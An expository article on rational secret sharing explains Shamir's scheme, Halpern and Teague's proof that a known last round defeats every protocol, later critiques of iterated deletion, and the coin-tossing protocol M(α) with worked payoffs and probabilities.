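# Rational secret sharing without a trusted mediator: the Halpern–Teague and Kol–Naor protocols and their weaknesses

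## Why selfish players keep their shares to themselves

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for splitting a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, into pieces called shares that go to different people. A large enough group can pool its shares and recover the secret, while a smaller group learns nothing. Rational secret sharing is the study of what happens when the people holding the shares are selfish, meaning that each wants the secret and would rather the others did not get it. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, posed the problem and showed that the usual way of recovering a secret, in which everyone announces a share, fails among such people. They also gave the first protocol, or set of instructions for who sends what and when, intended to fix this, but it required the person who had made the shares to remain available. Kol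 and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, later removed that requirement, but the shares in their protocol have no upper limit on length.

### Splitting a secret

In m-out-of-n secret sharing, an honest party called the dealer splits a secret among n players so that any m of them can recover it and fewer than m learn nothing about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, they need 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number.

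The idea is that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. For 2-out-of-3 sharing, the dealer draws a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, picks the slope at random, and gives each player the height at one other place. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer happens to pick the slope 3, so that the line is 7 + 3x:

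- player 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10
- player 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- player 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

If players 1 and 2 pool their shares, they see the height change by 2 − 10 = −8 over one step, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and going back one step from player 1's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Players 1 and 3 see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

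On their own, player 1 knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on up to a secret of 10, which would require a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so player 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share. This depends on the modular arithmetic. In ordinary whole numbers, player 2 would hold 13, which is the secret plus twice the slope, and could work out that the secret is odd.

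For larger m, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree m − 1, which takes at least m points to determine. The prime must be larger than both the secret and n.

### What the players want

The traditional analysis divides the players into good ones, who follow instructions, and at most n − m bad ones, who may not. Shamir's scheme then works because at least m good players remain to pool their shares. Halpern and Teague instead suppose that every player is rational and acts to maximize its expected payoff. They assume that a player's payoff depends only on who learns the secret, that a player always prefers learning it to not learning it, and that, if its own result is the same either way, a player prefers that fewer of the others learn it.

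Halpern and Teague use "fewer" in a narrow sense. A player always prefers to remove another player from the group that learns the secret, but Halpern and Teague do not rank two groups when neither contains the other, so a player may care mostly about keeping the secret from one particular rival. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, compare groups only by size.

Selfish players keep their shares to themselves because they want to stop others from learning the secret. A player without this preference would lose nothing by announcing its share. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) point out in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* that Halpern and Teague need this preference only for their impossibility proof, and that their protocol works without it.

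Most of what follows uses only four payoffs. The notation is from Asharov and Lindell's *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, and the values on the right are the example used for all the protocols below.

| Who learns the secret | Player's payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The player alone | U+ | 4 |
| Everyone | U | 1 |
| Nobody | U− | 0 |
| Only others | U−− | 0 |

A player receives a fifth payoff, Uf, when it does not learn the true secret and another player accepts a false one. This payoff matters only when players speak in turn.

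### When every share is needed

Suppose two players each need the other's share. The dealer has signed the shares, so a player cannot pass off a false one and can only send the true share or stay silent. Both players choose simultaneously. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 sends | Player 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sends** | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

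A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both players sending their shares is not a Nash equilibrium, since either could get 4 instead of 1 by staying silent. The same is true whenever all the shares are needed (m = n), because a player who stays silent while the others send has every share and leaves the others one short. Both players staying silent is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who sends alone gives away its share and gets nothing in return.

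Asharov and Lindell say that all earlier work set U− equal to U−−, and they object that a rival alone learning the secret can be far worse for a player than neither player learning it. This is a little unfair to Halpern and Teague, whose preferences already rank the two outcomes. The running example sets the two values equal to keep the arithmetic short. If U−− were below 0, the table would be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused.

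### When there are shares to spare

With m less than n, the case for silence is less obvious. Suppose all three holders of the shares 10, 2 and 5 are present and any two shares are enough. This is what player 1's choice does:

| What the others do | If player 1 sends | If player 1 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sends | Players 2 and 3 learn | Nobody learns |
| Only player 2 sends | All three learn | Players 1 and 3 learn |
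| Both send | All three learn | All three learn |

Everyone sending is now a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone stays silent changes nothing when the other two shares are already public. But silence weakly dominates sending, which means that silence is never worse for player 1 and sometimes better. It is better in the top two rows because fewer of the other players learn the secret, which Halpern and Teague assume each player prefers.

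For general m, a player's share makes a difference in two situations. If exactly m − 1 others send their shares, the player learns the secret either way, but staying silent keeps those who sent from learning it. If exactly m − 2 others send, the player cannot learn the secret, and sending its share would let the others who stayed silent learn it. Gordon and Katz, who otherwise set out the cases most clearly, overlook this effect and write that nobody learns the secret in the m − 2 case. Correcting this strengthens the argument for staying silent.

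They also point out that the incentive to send a share depends on how many players turn up to recover the secret, not on how many shares the dealer issued. If only two of the three holders appear, both shares are needed, so the game is the one in the two-player table, where sending is not even an equilibrium.

Halpern and Teague reject the equilibrium in which everyone sends, because each player has a strategy that is never worse. They require a protocol to be a Nash equilibrium that also survives iterated deletion, which means removing every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that has become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on until no weakly dominated strategies remain. They remove all such strategies at each step because removing only some of them can change which ones are left at the end. In the 2-out-of-3 exchange, the first step removes sending and leaves only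 silence.

Katz's *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* illustrates the later steps with a small game in which one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the first player to choose up and the second to choose left, and each then gets 10. But down does as well as up against left and better against right, so up is weakly dominated and is deleted. Against down, the second player gets 0 from left and 2 from right, so left is deleted too, and each player ends with 2. Deletion can therefore eliminate an outcome that both players prefer, and Katz describes the case for avoiding weakly dominated strategies as less clear than the case for avoiding strategies that are always worse.

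Later protocols use two variants of Nash equilibrium. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who deviates ends up worse off. Everyone sending their share in the 2-out-of-3 exchange is not a strict equilibrium, because a player who stays silent is no worse off. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating.

### How likely a cheat must be to succeed

In the simple exchange with m = n, a player who stays silent while the others send is certain to end up as the only one who knows the secret. A protocol can do better if it makes cheating a gamble. Suppose a cheat succeeds with probability p and brings U+, and otherwise leaves the cheat with some lower payoff L. Following the protocol brings U. Cheating pays only if

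pU+ + (1 − p)L > U,

which rearranges to

p > c, where c = (U − L) / (U+ − L).

Asharov and Lindell call this ratio the aborting threshold and take L to be U−−, the worst possible payoff. Abraham and colleagues get the same ratio with L as the payoff when nobody learns the secret. In the running example both are 0, so c = 1/4. A cheat that works one time in ten is worth 0.4 on average, less than the 1 from cooperating, but one that works half the time is worth 2. The more a player values being the only one to know the secret, the lower the threshold. If U+ is 100, for example, a cheat that succeeds slightly more than one time in a hundred is worth trying.

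The calculation treats a sure payoff of 1 and a one-in-four chance of 4 as equally good. Katz calls this indifference to risk generally unrealistic, though it is the standard assumption in the field. Computing the threshold also requires numerical values for the players' preferences, which is much more than knowing how they rank the outcomes.

Players must also expect more from cooperating than from guessing the secret. In *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache compare U with a player's expected payoff from guessing at random while the others learn nothing. With the example payoffs and eleven equally likely secrets, guessing has an expected payoff of 4/11, well below the 1 from cooperating. If the secret were a single bit, the expected payoff from guessing would be 2, and no player would have a reason to take part. With these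 payoffs, cooperating is better than guessing only if the secret has more than four equally likely values.

Kol and Naor observe that players can punish a selfish opponent who wants the secret by refusing to cooperate further. This threat does not work against a malicious attacker who does not care about learning the secret. Fairness among selfish players can therefore be possible in settings where the usual cryptographic model rules it out.

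### Mediators, dealers and channels

A trusted mediator would remove the difficulty. The players would send their shares privately to the mediator, who would announce the secret to everyone at once if at least m shares arrived and otherwise say nothing. If exactly m − 1 others have sent their shares, a player's share determines whether everyone or no one learns the secret, and the player prefers that everyone does. In every other case, the player's share makes no difference. Sending therefore weakly dominates staying silent, whereas the reverse is true when players broadcast their shares to one another. Shamir's example of signing company cheques includes such a mediator, a device that produces a signature when any three executives insert their magnetic cards and then destroys its temporary copy of the key. Research on rational secret sharing examines what the executives could do without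 the device.

The dealer is also a trusted party, but unlike a mediator, it knows the secret from the start and can leave after making and signing the shares. A mediator doesn't need to know anything beforehand but must be present at the end. Halpern and Teague treat the dealer as honest and outside the game. The two roles are harder to tell apart when a protocol needs an online dealer, one who also takes part while the players recover the secret. Gordon and Katz call this inconvenient at best and say that at worst it puts the point of the problem in doubt. A dealer who is still available and honest could simply tell everyone the secret.

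The other large assumption concerns the channel. Under simultaneous broadcast, all players choose their messages for a round before seeing anyone else's. Under non-simultaneous broadcast, one player speaks at a time, so later speakers hear earlier ones. If two players exchange shares in turn, the second can learn the secret from the first player's share and then stop without sending their own. The first player knows this and so does not speak. Gordon and Katz conclude that if players can wait and listen, all of them will wait and nobody will ever broadcast. Their argument rules out the simple exchange but not every protocol, since Kol and Naor later found an approximate solution for players who speak in turn.

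Simultaneity is hard to achieve on a real network, where messages take time to arrive and anyone can claim to have been delayed. Chor and Rabin, in *Achieving independence in logarithmic number of rounds* (1987), describe getting several computers to commit to independently chosen values as "a significantly harder task than mere agreement". The independence requirement also needs careful definition. Hevia and Micciancio (2006), in *Simultaneous Broadcast Revisited*, compared three published versions and found that they are not all equivalent.

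Players could imitate a simultaneous channel by sending locked messages and unlocking them once all have arrived. This stops players from basing their messages on the others', but whoever unlocks last can read every other message and then refuse to unlock their own. Kol and Naor note that the cryptographic work on imitating simultaneous channels does not account for this kind of self-interest. Gordon and Katz defend the assumption of simultaneous channels as at least weaker than the sealed envelopes and ballot boxes that some rival solutions rely on.

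The simple exchange fails even with a perfect simultaneous channel, which both payoff tables for sending and silence already assume. However, the channel forces players to decide whether to cheat before they can see whether cheating will work. A protocol can use that ignorance to push the chance that cheating succeeds below c, provided the players cannot tell which round will be the last. Halpern and Teague proved that a protocol fails if the last round is known.

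## Halpern and Teague's proof that a known last round defeats every protocol

Halpern and Teague proved that adding rounds to the simple one-round exchange does not make it work if everyone knows an upper limit on the number of rounds, however high. This holds even if the players pass shares around privately, release them in stages, or stop dealing with anyone who holds back. The standard protocols for jointly computing a function all have such a limit, and so do all the protocols for fairly exchanging secrets that Halpern and Teague could find.

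### What the theorem assumes

Halpern and Teague label their three assumptions about preferences U1 (only who learns the secret matters), U2 (learning it is better than not) and U3 (otherwise, the fewer others learn it, the better). Their Theorem 3.1 is that, for such players, no protocol for m-out-of-n secret sharing meets all of these conditions:

- the game is finite, so play always ends by some fixed round
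- the recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium
- those strategies survive iterated deletion
- at least one player learns the secret

The last condition asks for very little, so the theorem excludes unfair protocols as well as fair ones.

As before, the dealer signs the shares, and they are atomic, so a player sends a whole share or nothing. Players may send private messages as well as broadcasts, and every message takes exactly one round to arrive. Real players could leak a share bit by bit, and Halpern and Teague address this with a second theorem, about computing a function jointly, in which payoffs can depend on partial information such as the first half of the secret. A fixed limit on the running time defeats every protocol in that setting too.

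Reyzin's *Rational Secret Sharing* (2007) lists common knowledge of the round limit among the proof's requirements. Each player must know the limit, know that the others know it, and so on, because the proof relies on players predicting one another's reasoning.

### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose three players need all three shares and have three rounds. They might try this:

1. Player 1 sends its share privately to player 2, player 2 sends its own to player 3, and player 3 sends its own to player 1.
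2. Each player announces whether a share has arrived.
3. If all three shares have arrived, every player broadcasts the two it now holds.

With the example payoffs, this is a Nash equilibrium. If a player withholds its share in round 1, the player who should have received it complains in round 2 and everyone stops. Nobody has more than two shares at that point, so the cheater gets 0 instead of 1. A player who stays silent in round 3 gains nothing, because the other two together broadcast all three shares.

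Iterated deletion defeats this protocol by working backward from the last round. In round 3, sending a share cannot benefit a player, because no time is left for a reply, and it can do harm. Suppose player 2 unexpectedly stays silent while player 3 broadcasts its two shares. Players 1 and 2 then have the secret, and player 3 lacks only player 1's share. If player 1 broadcasts, player 3 also learns the secret, which player 1 would rather avoid. Silence in round 3 is therefore never worse than sending and sometimes better, so deletion removes the strategies that send useful shares in that round.

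Round 2 is now effectively the last round, so the same reasoning eliminates sending there. In round 1, player 1 cannot affect whether player 3's share arrives, because both choose at the same time, and no useful share will follow later. But player 1's share might give player 2 enough shares to reconstruct the secret, if player 3 also sends player 2 a share. Sending in round 1 is therefore eliminated too, and no player sends any shares.

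With a limit of N rounds, no strategy that ever sends a share survives more than N steps of deletion. Halpern and Teague compare the argument to the one for a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, in which rational players defect from the first round.

### Why the full proof is harder

At each step of deletion, dominance is judged only against the strategies that the other players still have. To delete a strategy that sends at some point, the proof compares it with one that behaves identically until then and falls silent afterward. It is easy to show that the silent strategy is no worse, but earlier steps may already have deleted it, and a deleted strategy cannot be used to eliminate another.

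Suppose that in 3-out-of-3 sharing, player 1 has all three shares and knows that player 3 does too, but thinks player 2 may have only its own. Player 1 wants to keep player 2 from learning the secret, but player 3 might still send player 2 something. Player 1 should therefore let player 3 know that it has all the shares, so that player 3 realizes only player 2 lacks them. The second step of deletion removes strategies in which player 1 fails to do this, including complete silence.

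The other players' strategies cause a similar difficulty. Sending a share does harm only if another player needs that share, for instance because m − 2 others send theirs at the same moment. If earlier steps had deleted every strategy that could lead to this situation, sending would be harmless and would survive deletion. Halpern and Teague call it "surprisingly difficult" to prove that all the necessary strategies remain.

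Halpern and Teague solve this by working out almost exactly which strategies each step deletes. The list depends on what players know about one another's shares and on how many rounds remain, with special cases for 2-out-of-2, 3-out-of-3, 3-out-of-4 and 4-out-of-4 sharing. In one 3-out-of-3 case, a player should not give another so much information that the other has no reason left to send anything back. From the fifth step on, the list follows a regular pattern. According to Proposition 3.1, the first k steps delete every strategy on the list for those steps and no other deterministic strategy. The proposition does not specify exactly when randomized strategies are deleted, but the induction does not need that. The published paper is an extended abstract and gives the proposition without a proof, so readers can follow the induction but cannot check every case from the paper alone.

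### The mistaken result for two players

Halpern and Teague drew a stronger conclusion for 2-out-of-2 sharing. No such protocol can be a Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion, even if the game can go on forever (Corollary 3.1).

Two steps of deleting strategies seem to be enough here, although backward induction cannot be used because the game is endless. A player who already has the other's share knows the secret, while the other still lacks that player's share, so the first step removes strategies in which such a player sends its share. A player who sends first can then expect no reply, so the second step removes sending first. Sending simultaneously does not help either, because a player would receive the other's share in that round whether or not it sent its own.

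The corollary is false. Abraham and colleagues, including Halpern, accept that deletion removes the strategies in which a player sends its share to the other. But it doesn't follow that any successful protocol must use one of those strategies. That would be true only if players realized when they were sending a share that matters, and a protocol can keep them from knowing.

Gordon and Katz identify a slightly different problem. They write that the proof "appears to be correct" but implicitly assumes that the dealer gives out only valid shares of the secret. The model does not require this. If some of the shares are decoys, a player who has just received one may have learned nothing and still need the other player's help, which undermines the first step of deletion. Gordon and Katz used decoys to build a two-player protocol that contradicts the corollary.

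The mistake does not affect the theorem about a known last round, as Abraham and colleagues say in a footnote. Decoys make a player unsure whether its share matters, but the other players cannot respond to what it does in the last round, whether or not its share matters.

With two players and a deadline, no protocol is even a Nash equilibrium, so the proof doesn't need iterated deletion. If both players follow the protocol, there is a last round in which either might send a share that the other needs. The sender can expect nothing useful after that round, and nobody else can supply the missing share, so by U3 the sender does better to withhold it.

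### A bad strategy that survives deletion

Kol and Naor criticize the use of survival under iterated deletion to distinguish good protocols from bad ones. Such a test should at least reject the simple exchange, but they show that in an endless game it often does not.

In their model the dealer issues fresh shares before each round, so players cannot combine shares from different rounds. Each player either broadcasts its current share or stays silent, and the game never ends. The strategy "talk once" is to broadcast in the first round and stay silent afterward. When m is less than n, all players using "talk once" is the same equilibrium that Halpern and Teague rejected in the simple exchange, except that the simple exchange has a last round.

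By Theorem A.3, talk once survives iterated deletion whenever 2 < m < n. Every other deterministic strategy that depends only on who has broadcast in which rounds also survives, including never broadcasting.

To show that a strategy is not weakly dominated by another, the proof finds what Kol and Naor call a savior, a way for the other players to behave that makes that strategy the better choice. In 3-out-of-4 sharing, for example, permanent silence does not weakly dominate talking once for player 1. Suppose the other three say nothing in the first round, then all broadcast in the second if and only if player 1 spoke in the first. Player 1 then gets a payoff of 1 by talking once and 0 by staying silent.

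In general, suppose that some strategy T is meant to weakly dominate S. There must be some run of the game in which T does better. Let t be the first round of that run in which S and T act differently. The savior has the other players repeat their moves from the run before round t, stay silent in round t itself, react in round t + 1, and then stay silent forever. Their reaction depends on who knew the secret before round t:

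- If everyone knew it, nothing that happened from round t onwards could affect the payoffs. T cannot have done better, so this case is impossible.
- If the player knew it but someone else did not, the others broadcast in round t + 1 unless the player has acted as S prescribes. A player using S keeps its advantage, while one using T risks everyone learning the secret.
- If the player did not know it, the others broadcast in round t + 1 only if the player has acted as S prescribes. A player using S learns the secret, while one using T risks never learning it.

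The limits on m come from the middle case. S may tell the player to broadcast in round t, and with m = 2 that single share would reveal the secret. The threat to reveal the secret to everyone works only if the other n − 1 players hold at least m shares between them, so m must be less than n.

The savior strategies also depend only on who has broadcast in which rounds, so they have saviors too. The first step of deletion removes none of these strategies, so all the saviors remain at the second step, and the same holds at every later step.

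This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, because a savior always needs a later round in which to reward or punish, and a game with a deadline has no round after the last. But the comparison is awkward for the test. With four players and a threshold of three, the protocol in which everyone announces a share in round 1 fails the test if the game then stops, but passes if the players could, in principle, continue forever.

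Kol and Naor anticipate the objection that talk once hardly counts as a strategy for an endless game, since anything happens in only one round. In their longer version, the players broadcast random bits each round until the bits add up to an even number. In the next round everyone broadcasts a share, and then they all fall silent. This strategy still survives deletion, even though everyone can tell when the decisive round is next. Theorem 3.1 therefore applies when the limit on rounds is fixed in advance, but not when players merely recognize the decisive round when it arrives.

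Halpern and Teague left many details of their model unstated, so Kol and Naor had to reconstruct it. Their reconstruction leaves out private messages. Kol and Naor say that the result also holds under other rules for ending the game.

### The game theorists' case against iterated deletion

The usual reason to avoid weakly dominated strategies is caution. As *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) recalls, a strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives every combination of the others' strategies a positive probability. Iterated deletion starts from this caution but then has players disregard some of the others' strategies altogether.

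Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, asked what follows if it is common knowledge that everyone avoids weakly dominated strategies. In some games the answer differs from the result of iterated deletion, and in others there are several answers. There are also games in which the assumption contradicts itself, such as one of this form:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
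| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 should avoid Bottom, which is worse than Top if player 2 chooses Right and otherwise equally good. Player 2 can work this out and chooses Left. But if player 1 is sure of Left, Top and Bottom are equally good, so player 1 no longer has a reason to avoid Bottom. Player 2 then can't rule out Bottom, so Right is reasonable again, and player 1 again has a reason to avoid Bottom. Iterated deletion stops this circle only because a deleted strategy never returns, even when the reason for deleting it no longer holds.

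The same thing happens in secret sharing when m is at least 3. Players delete the strategy of sending their share because others might send too, and one more share could then complete somebody's set. Once deletion has finished, nobody sends, so a single share would reveal nothing and sending it would be harmless. The problem does not arise when m = 2, since even one share would reveal the secret to the others.

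Kol and Naor also cite Stahl, who identified the beliefs that iterated deletion requires. Players must regard strategies deleted at an earlier step as infinitely less likely than those deleted later. In a game with a deadline, this roughly means treating a share sent in the last round as infinitely less likely than one sent in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Kol and Naor find such restrictions on beliefs hard to justify.

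Game theorists have since found better foundations for iterated deletion. In *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, Catonini and De Vito (2023) derive it for finite games from the assumption that players are cautiously rational and share a suitably cautious belief that the others are too. Theorem 3.1 is also about finite games, so their result answers the objection that the theorem's test is incoherent. However, the result gives no reason to think that real players would work through hundreds of steps of deletion.

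### What remains of the theorem

For two players, the argument against a known deadline is solid because it relies only on Nash equilibrium. For three or more, the theorem depends on iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Without it, the theorem would fail, because the three-round protocol for passing shares around has a known deadline and is a Nash equilibrium. When m is less than n, even the one-round exchange is a Nash equilibrium.

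Halpern and Teague acknowledge this dependence, remarking that the theorem does not hold for trembling-hand equilibrium. That standard requires each strategy to remain a best response when the others make mistakes with some tiny probability. The theorem therefore also fails for the weaker standards of subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game, and sequential equilibrium, which also requires players to hold consistent beliefs about what they have not observed. The one-round 2-out-of-3 exchange, with everyone sending, meets both weaker standards. It is not a trembling-hand equilibrium, because any chance that another player forgets to send makes silence better. A counterexample for trembling-hand equilibrium would need more rounds, and Halpern and Teague do not give one.

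The theorem is still a good reason not to announce a deadline to players who might reason backwards from it. But removing the deadline is not enough to make a protocol sound. Talk once survives the deletion test, which shows that passing the test is poor evidence of soundness. Kol and Naor instead require a strict Nash equilibrium, a condition that talk once does not meet.

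## Halpern and Teague's coin-tossing protocol for three players

After ruling out every protocol with a known last round, Halpern and Teague proposed M(α), a protocol whose length depends on chance. It is for three players who need all three shares to recover the secret. In each iteration, the dealer issues fresh shares, and private coin tosses determine who sends a share. A player whose toss requires it to send does not know whether this iteration will reveal the secret.

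### A simple version and its flaw

Halpern and Teague start with a version that almost works. Each player tosses a coin and sends its share to the others if the coin lands heads. All players then reveal their coins, and for now we assume that nobody can lie about the result. If a player with heads has withheld its share, everyone stops permanently. If nobody has cheated and the secret has not yet been revealed, the dealer issues new shares of the same secret and the players toss again.

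A player with heads who withholds its share learns the secret alone only if both other coins also landed heads. With fair coins, this happens one time in four. Otherwise, the others see that it cheated and stop, so nobody learns the secret. With the example payoffs, cheating has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 4 = 1, the same as cooperating. A coin that lands heads slightly less than half the time would therefore deter a player from withholding.

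The flaw appears when everyone follows the protocol and exactly two coins land heads. The player with tails receives the other two shares and can reconstruct the secret, while the others still lack that player's share. The player with tails then has no reason to continue. With fair coins, the probability of exactly two heads is 3/8 and that of three heads is 1/8, so the secret first reaches a single player three times out of four. Biasing the coins toward tails to discourage cheating makes this worse, because it makes two heads even more likely relative to three.

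### The protocol step by step

M(α) avoids the flaw by letting the players find out whether the number of heads is odd before anyone sends a share. Heads is now 1 and tails is 0. The exclusive-or of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The players are arranged in a circle, so player 3's next player is player 1. Each iteration has five steps:

0. The dealer gives each player a new signed share of the secret.
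1. Each player i chooses a coin cᵢ, which is 1 with probability α, and a fair random bit aᵢ. It computes bᵢ = cᵢ ⊕ aᵢ, then privately sends aᵢ to the next player and bᵢ to the previous one.
2. Each player takes the b it has received, combines it with its own coin by exclusive-or, and sends the result privately to the previous player.
3. Each player combines the a it received in step 1, the bit it received in step 2 and its own coin. The result is p = c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃. If p = 1 and its own coin is 1, it sends its share to both other players.
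4. Each player counts the shares sent, including its own. If p = 0 and nobody sent a share, or p = 1 and exactly one player did, the players ask the dealer to start again. In any other case they stop, either because they have the secret or because someone has cheated.

A player also stops if a bit it is expecting fails to arrive.

From steps 1 and 2, each player learns only the exclusive-or of the other two coins. Player 1 gets a₃ from player 3 and b₃ ⊕ c₂ from player 2, who received b₃ from player 3. Since a₃ ⊕ b₃ = c₃, player 1 can combine the two bits to get c₂ ⊕ c₃. If coins 2 and 3 are both 1 and a₃ = 0, then b₃ = 1, so player 1 receives 0 from player 3 and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 from player 2. It would receive the same two bits if both coins were 0 and a₃ = 0, so these bits do not reveal which case holds. The other bit it receives, b₂, does not help either, because it is equally likely to be 0 or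 1 whatever player 2's coin is.

These are the eight possible results of the coin tosses, with their probabilities when α = 0.36:

| c₁, c₂, c₃ | p | Who sends a share | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Nobody | Restart | 26.2% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Player 1 | Restart | 14.7% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Player 2 | Restart | 14.7% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Player 3 | Restart | 14.7% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | Nobody | Restart | 8.3% |
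| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | Nobody | Restart | 8.3% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Nobody | Restart | 8.3% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Everyone | Everyone learns | 4.7% |

Two heads now make p = 0, so nobody sends anything. When only one player sends its share, the others each have only two of the three shares. If everyone is honest, either all three players learn the secret or none do.

The count in step 4 is enough to expose any player who withholds a share, so the players don't need to reveal their coins afterward, unlike in the simple version. When p = 1, either one or three players should send their shares. If one share is missing, the count is zero or two, and the other players stop.

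### The condition on α

Consider a player with p = 1 and a coin of 1, which is supposed to send its share. The other two coins are either both 1, with probability α², or both 0, with probability (1 − α)². Withholding succeeds only if they are both 1. Given what the player knows, the probability of success is

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

If withholding succeeds, the player gets U+. If it fails, the others stop and nobody learns the secret, so L in the aborting threshold is U−. Withholding does not pay as long as

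α² / (α² + (1 − α)²) < c, where c = (U − U−) / (U+ − U−).

Rearranging this gives α / (1 − α) < √(c / (1 − c)). In the running example, c = 1/4, so the right-hand side is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and α must be below about 0.366. At α = 0.36, withholding succeeds about 24% of the time and gives an expected utility of 0.96, slightly less than the 1 from cooperating. At α = 0.4, it would succeed 31% of the time and give an expected utility of 1.23. Since U+ > U > U− for every player, some positive α always satisfies the condition.

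Halpern and Teague also check for cheating in the earlier steps. If a player refuses to send a bit, the others stop. In step 1, a player who sends bits that do not match its coin is in effect choosing the coin with a different probability. This does not affect the other two coins, which alone determine whether withholding a share will succeed. In step 2, a player can send the wrong bit and make the previous player compute the wrong p. The other two players then have opposite values of p. Since each sends a share only if its p is 1, at most one of them will send, so the cheater cannot collect both missing shares.

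M(α) is therefore a Nash equilibrium for small enough α. Halpern and Teague also argue that it survives iterated deletion, though they published only a sketch of the proof. Because the game has no last round, their list of deleted deterministic strategies ends after four steps. They argue that a randomized strategy is safe from deletion if it randomizes only when the player does not yet know the secret and is not sending out any shares. M(α) meets this condition because the players choose their random bits before sending shares.

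The equilibrium is not strict, though, because a player loses nothing by departing from the recommended α. Gordon and Katz observe that a player who makes its coin land 1 more often may cause the secret to be revealed sooner, but that this does not change its payoff.

This indifference assumes that players care only about who learns the secret, not when. An impatient player would always choose 1. If player 2 expected player 1 to do so, it could work out player 3's coin from p, recognize the decisive iteration, and withhold its share. The protocol therefore needs players who are patient, or who at least believe that the others are.

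### How long it takes

An iteration reveals the secret with probability α³, so the players need 1/α³ iterations on average. Halpern and Teague count five rounds per iteration, so the protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average. With α = 0.36, this is about 21 iterations, or 107 rounds. The number of iterations has no upper limit, and the players have nearly a 1% chance of still not having the secret after 100 iterations.

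Halpern and Teague call the expected running time constant because it does not grow with the number of players. It does grow quickly with the temptation to cheat. If U stays at 1 and U− at 0:

| U+ | c | α must be below | Expected rounds at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.366 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 320 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.091 | about 6,560 |

When c is small, the largest safe α is close to √c, and all three coins must land 1 in the same iteration. The expected time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/c^1.5.

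### Larger groups and a threshold of two

For m-out-of-n sharing with m ≥ 3 and n > 3, Halpern and Teague divide the players into three groups. They choose m players to supply shares, including at least one from each group, and make one of the chosen players in each group its leader. The chosen players send their shares to their leaders, and the three leaders run M(α). When a leader's coin and p are both 1, the leader sends all of its group's shares to everyone.

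In 4-out-of-6 sharing, for example, the groups could be players 1 and 2, players 3 and 4, and players 5 and 6. Players 1, 2, 3 and 5 supply shares, and players 1, 3 and 5 lead. Player 2 gives its share to player 1, so player 1 holds two of the four shares and players 3 and 5 hold one each. If all three leaders' coins land 1, all six players receive the four shares.

A threshold of two needs a different method, because once one player sends its share, every other player with a share can recover the secret. Two players supply shares, and each splits its share into n − 1 subshares, one for every other player. The suppliers end up with one subshare each and everyone else with two. Each supplier also uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the others, without revealing its share, that it split the share honestly. The subshares then serve as the secrets in an n-out-of-n exchange.

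Gordon and Katz object that this last method works only if more than two players turn up, so it does not solve the problem as they define it.

Halpern and Teague also use M(α) as the last stage of a protocol for jointly computing a function of the players' private inputs. Standard protocols for this already keep intermediate results as shares, and M(α) replaces the final step, in which players pool their shares of the answer. The joint computation issues the new shares, so no dealer is needed. But this only works for functions whose inputs the players would report truthfully to a trusted party. Exclusive-or does not qualify, because a player who lies about its bit can work out the right answer while everyone else gets the wrong one.

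### What the protocol requires

For secret sharing, M(α) needs an online dealer. At α = 0.36, one player sends its share alone in 44% of iterations. If the players reused the same shares after a restart, the others could collect the missing ones over several iterations, so the dealer has to draw a new polynomial each time. The dealer must also be willing to continue indefinitely. If everyone knew when the dealer would stop, the protocol would have a deadline and Theorem 3.1 would apply.

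Reyzin adds that the dealer needs a private channel to each player throughout, which is more than it would need to broadcast the secret. Gordon and Katz later sketched a method for the players to generate the new shares jointly, and it also works for M(α).

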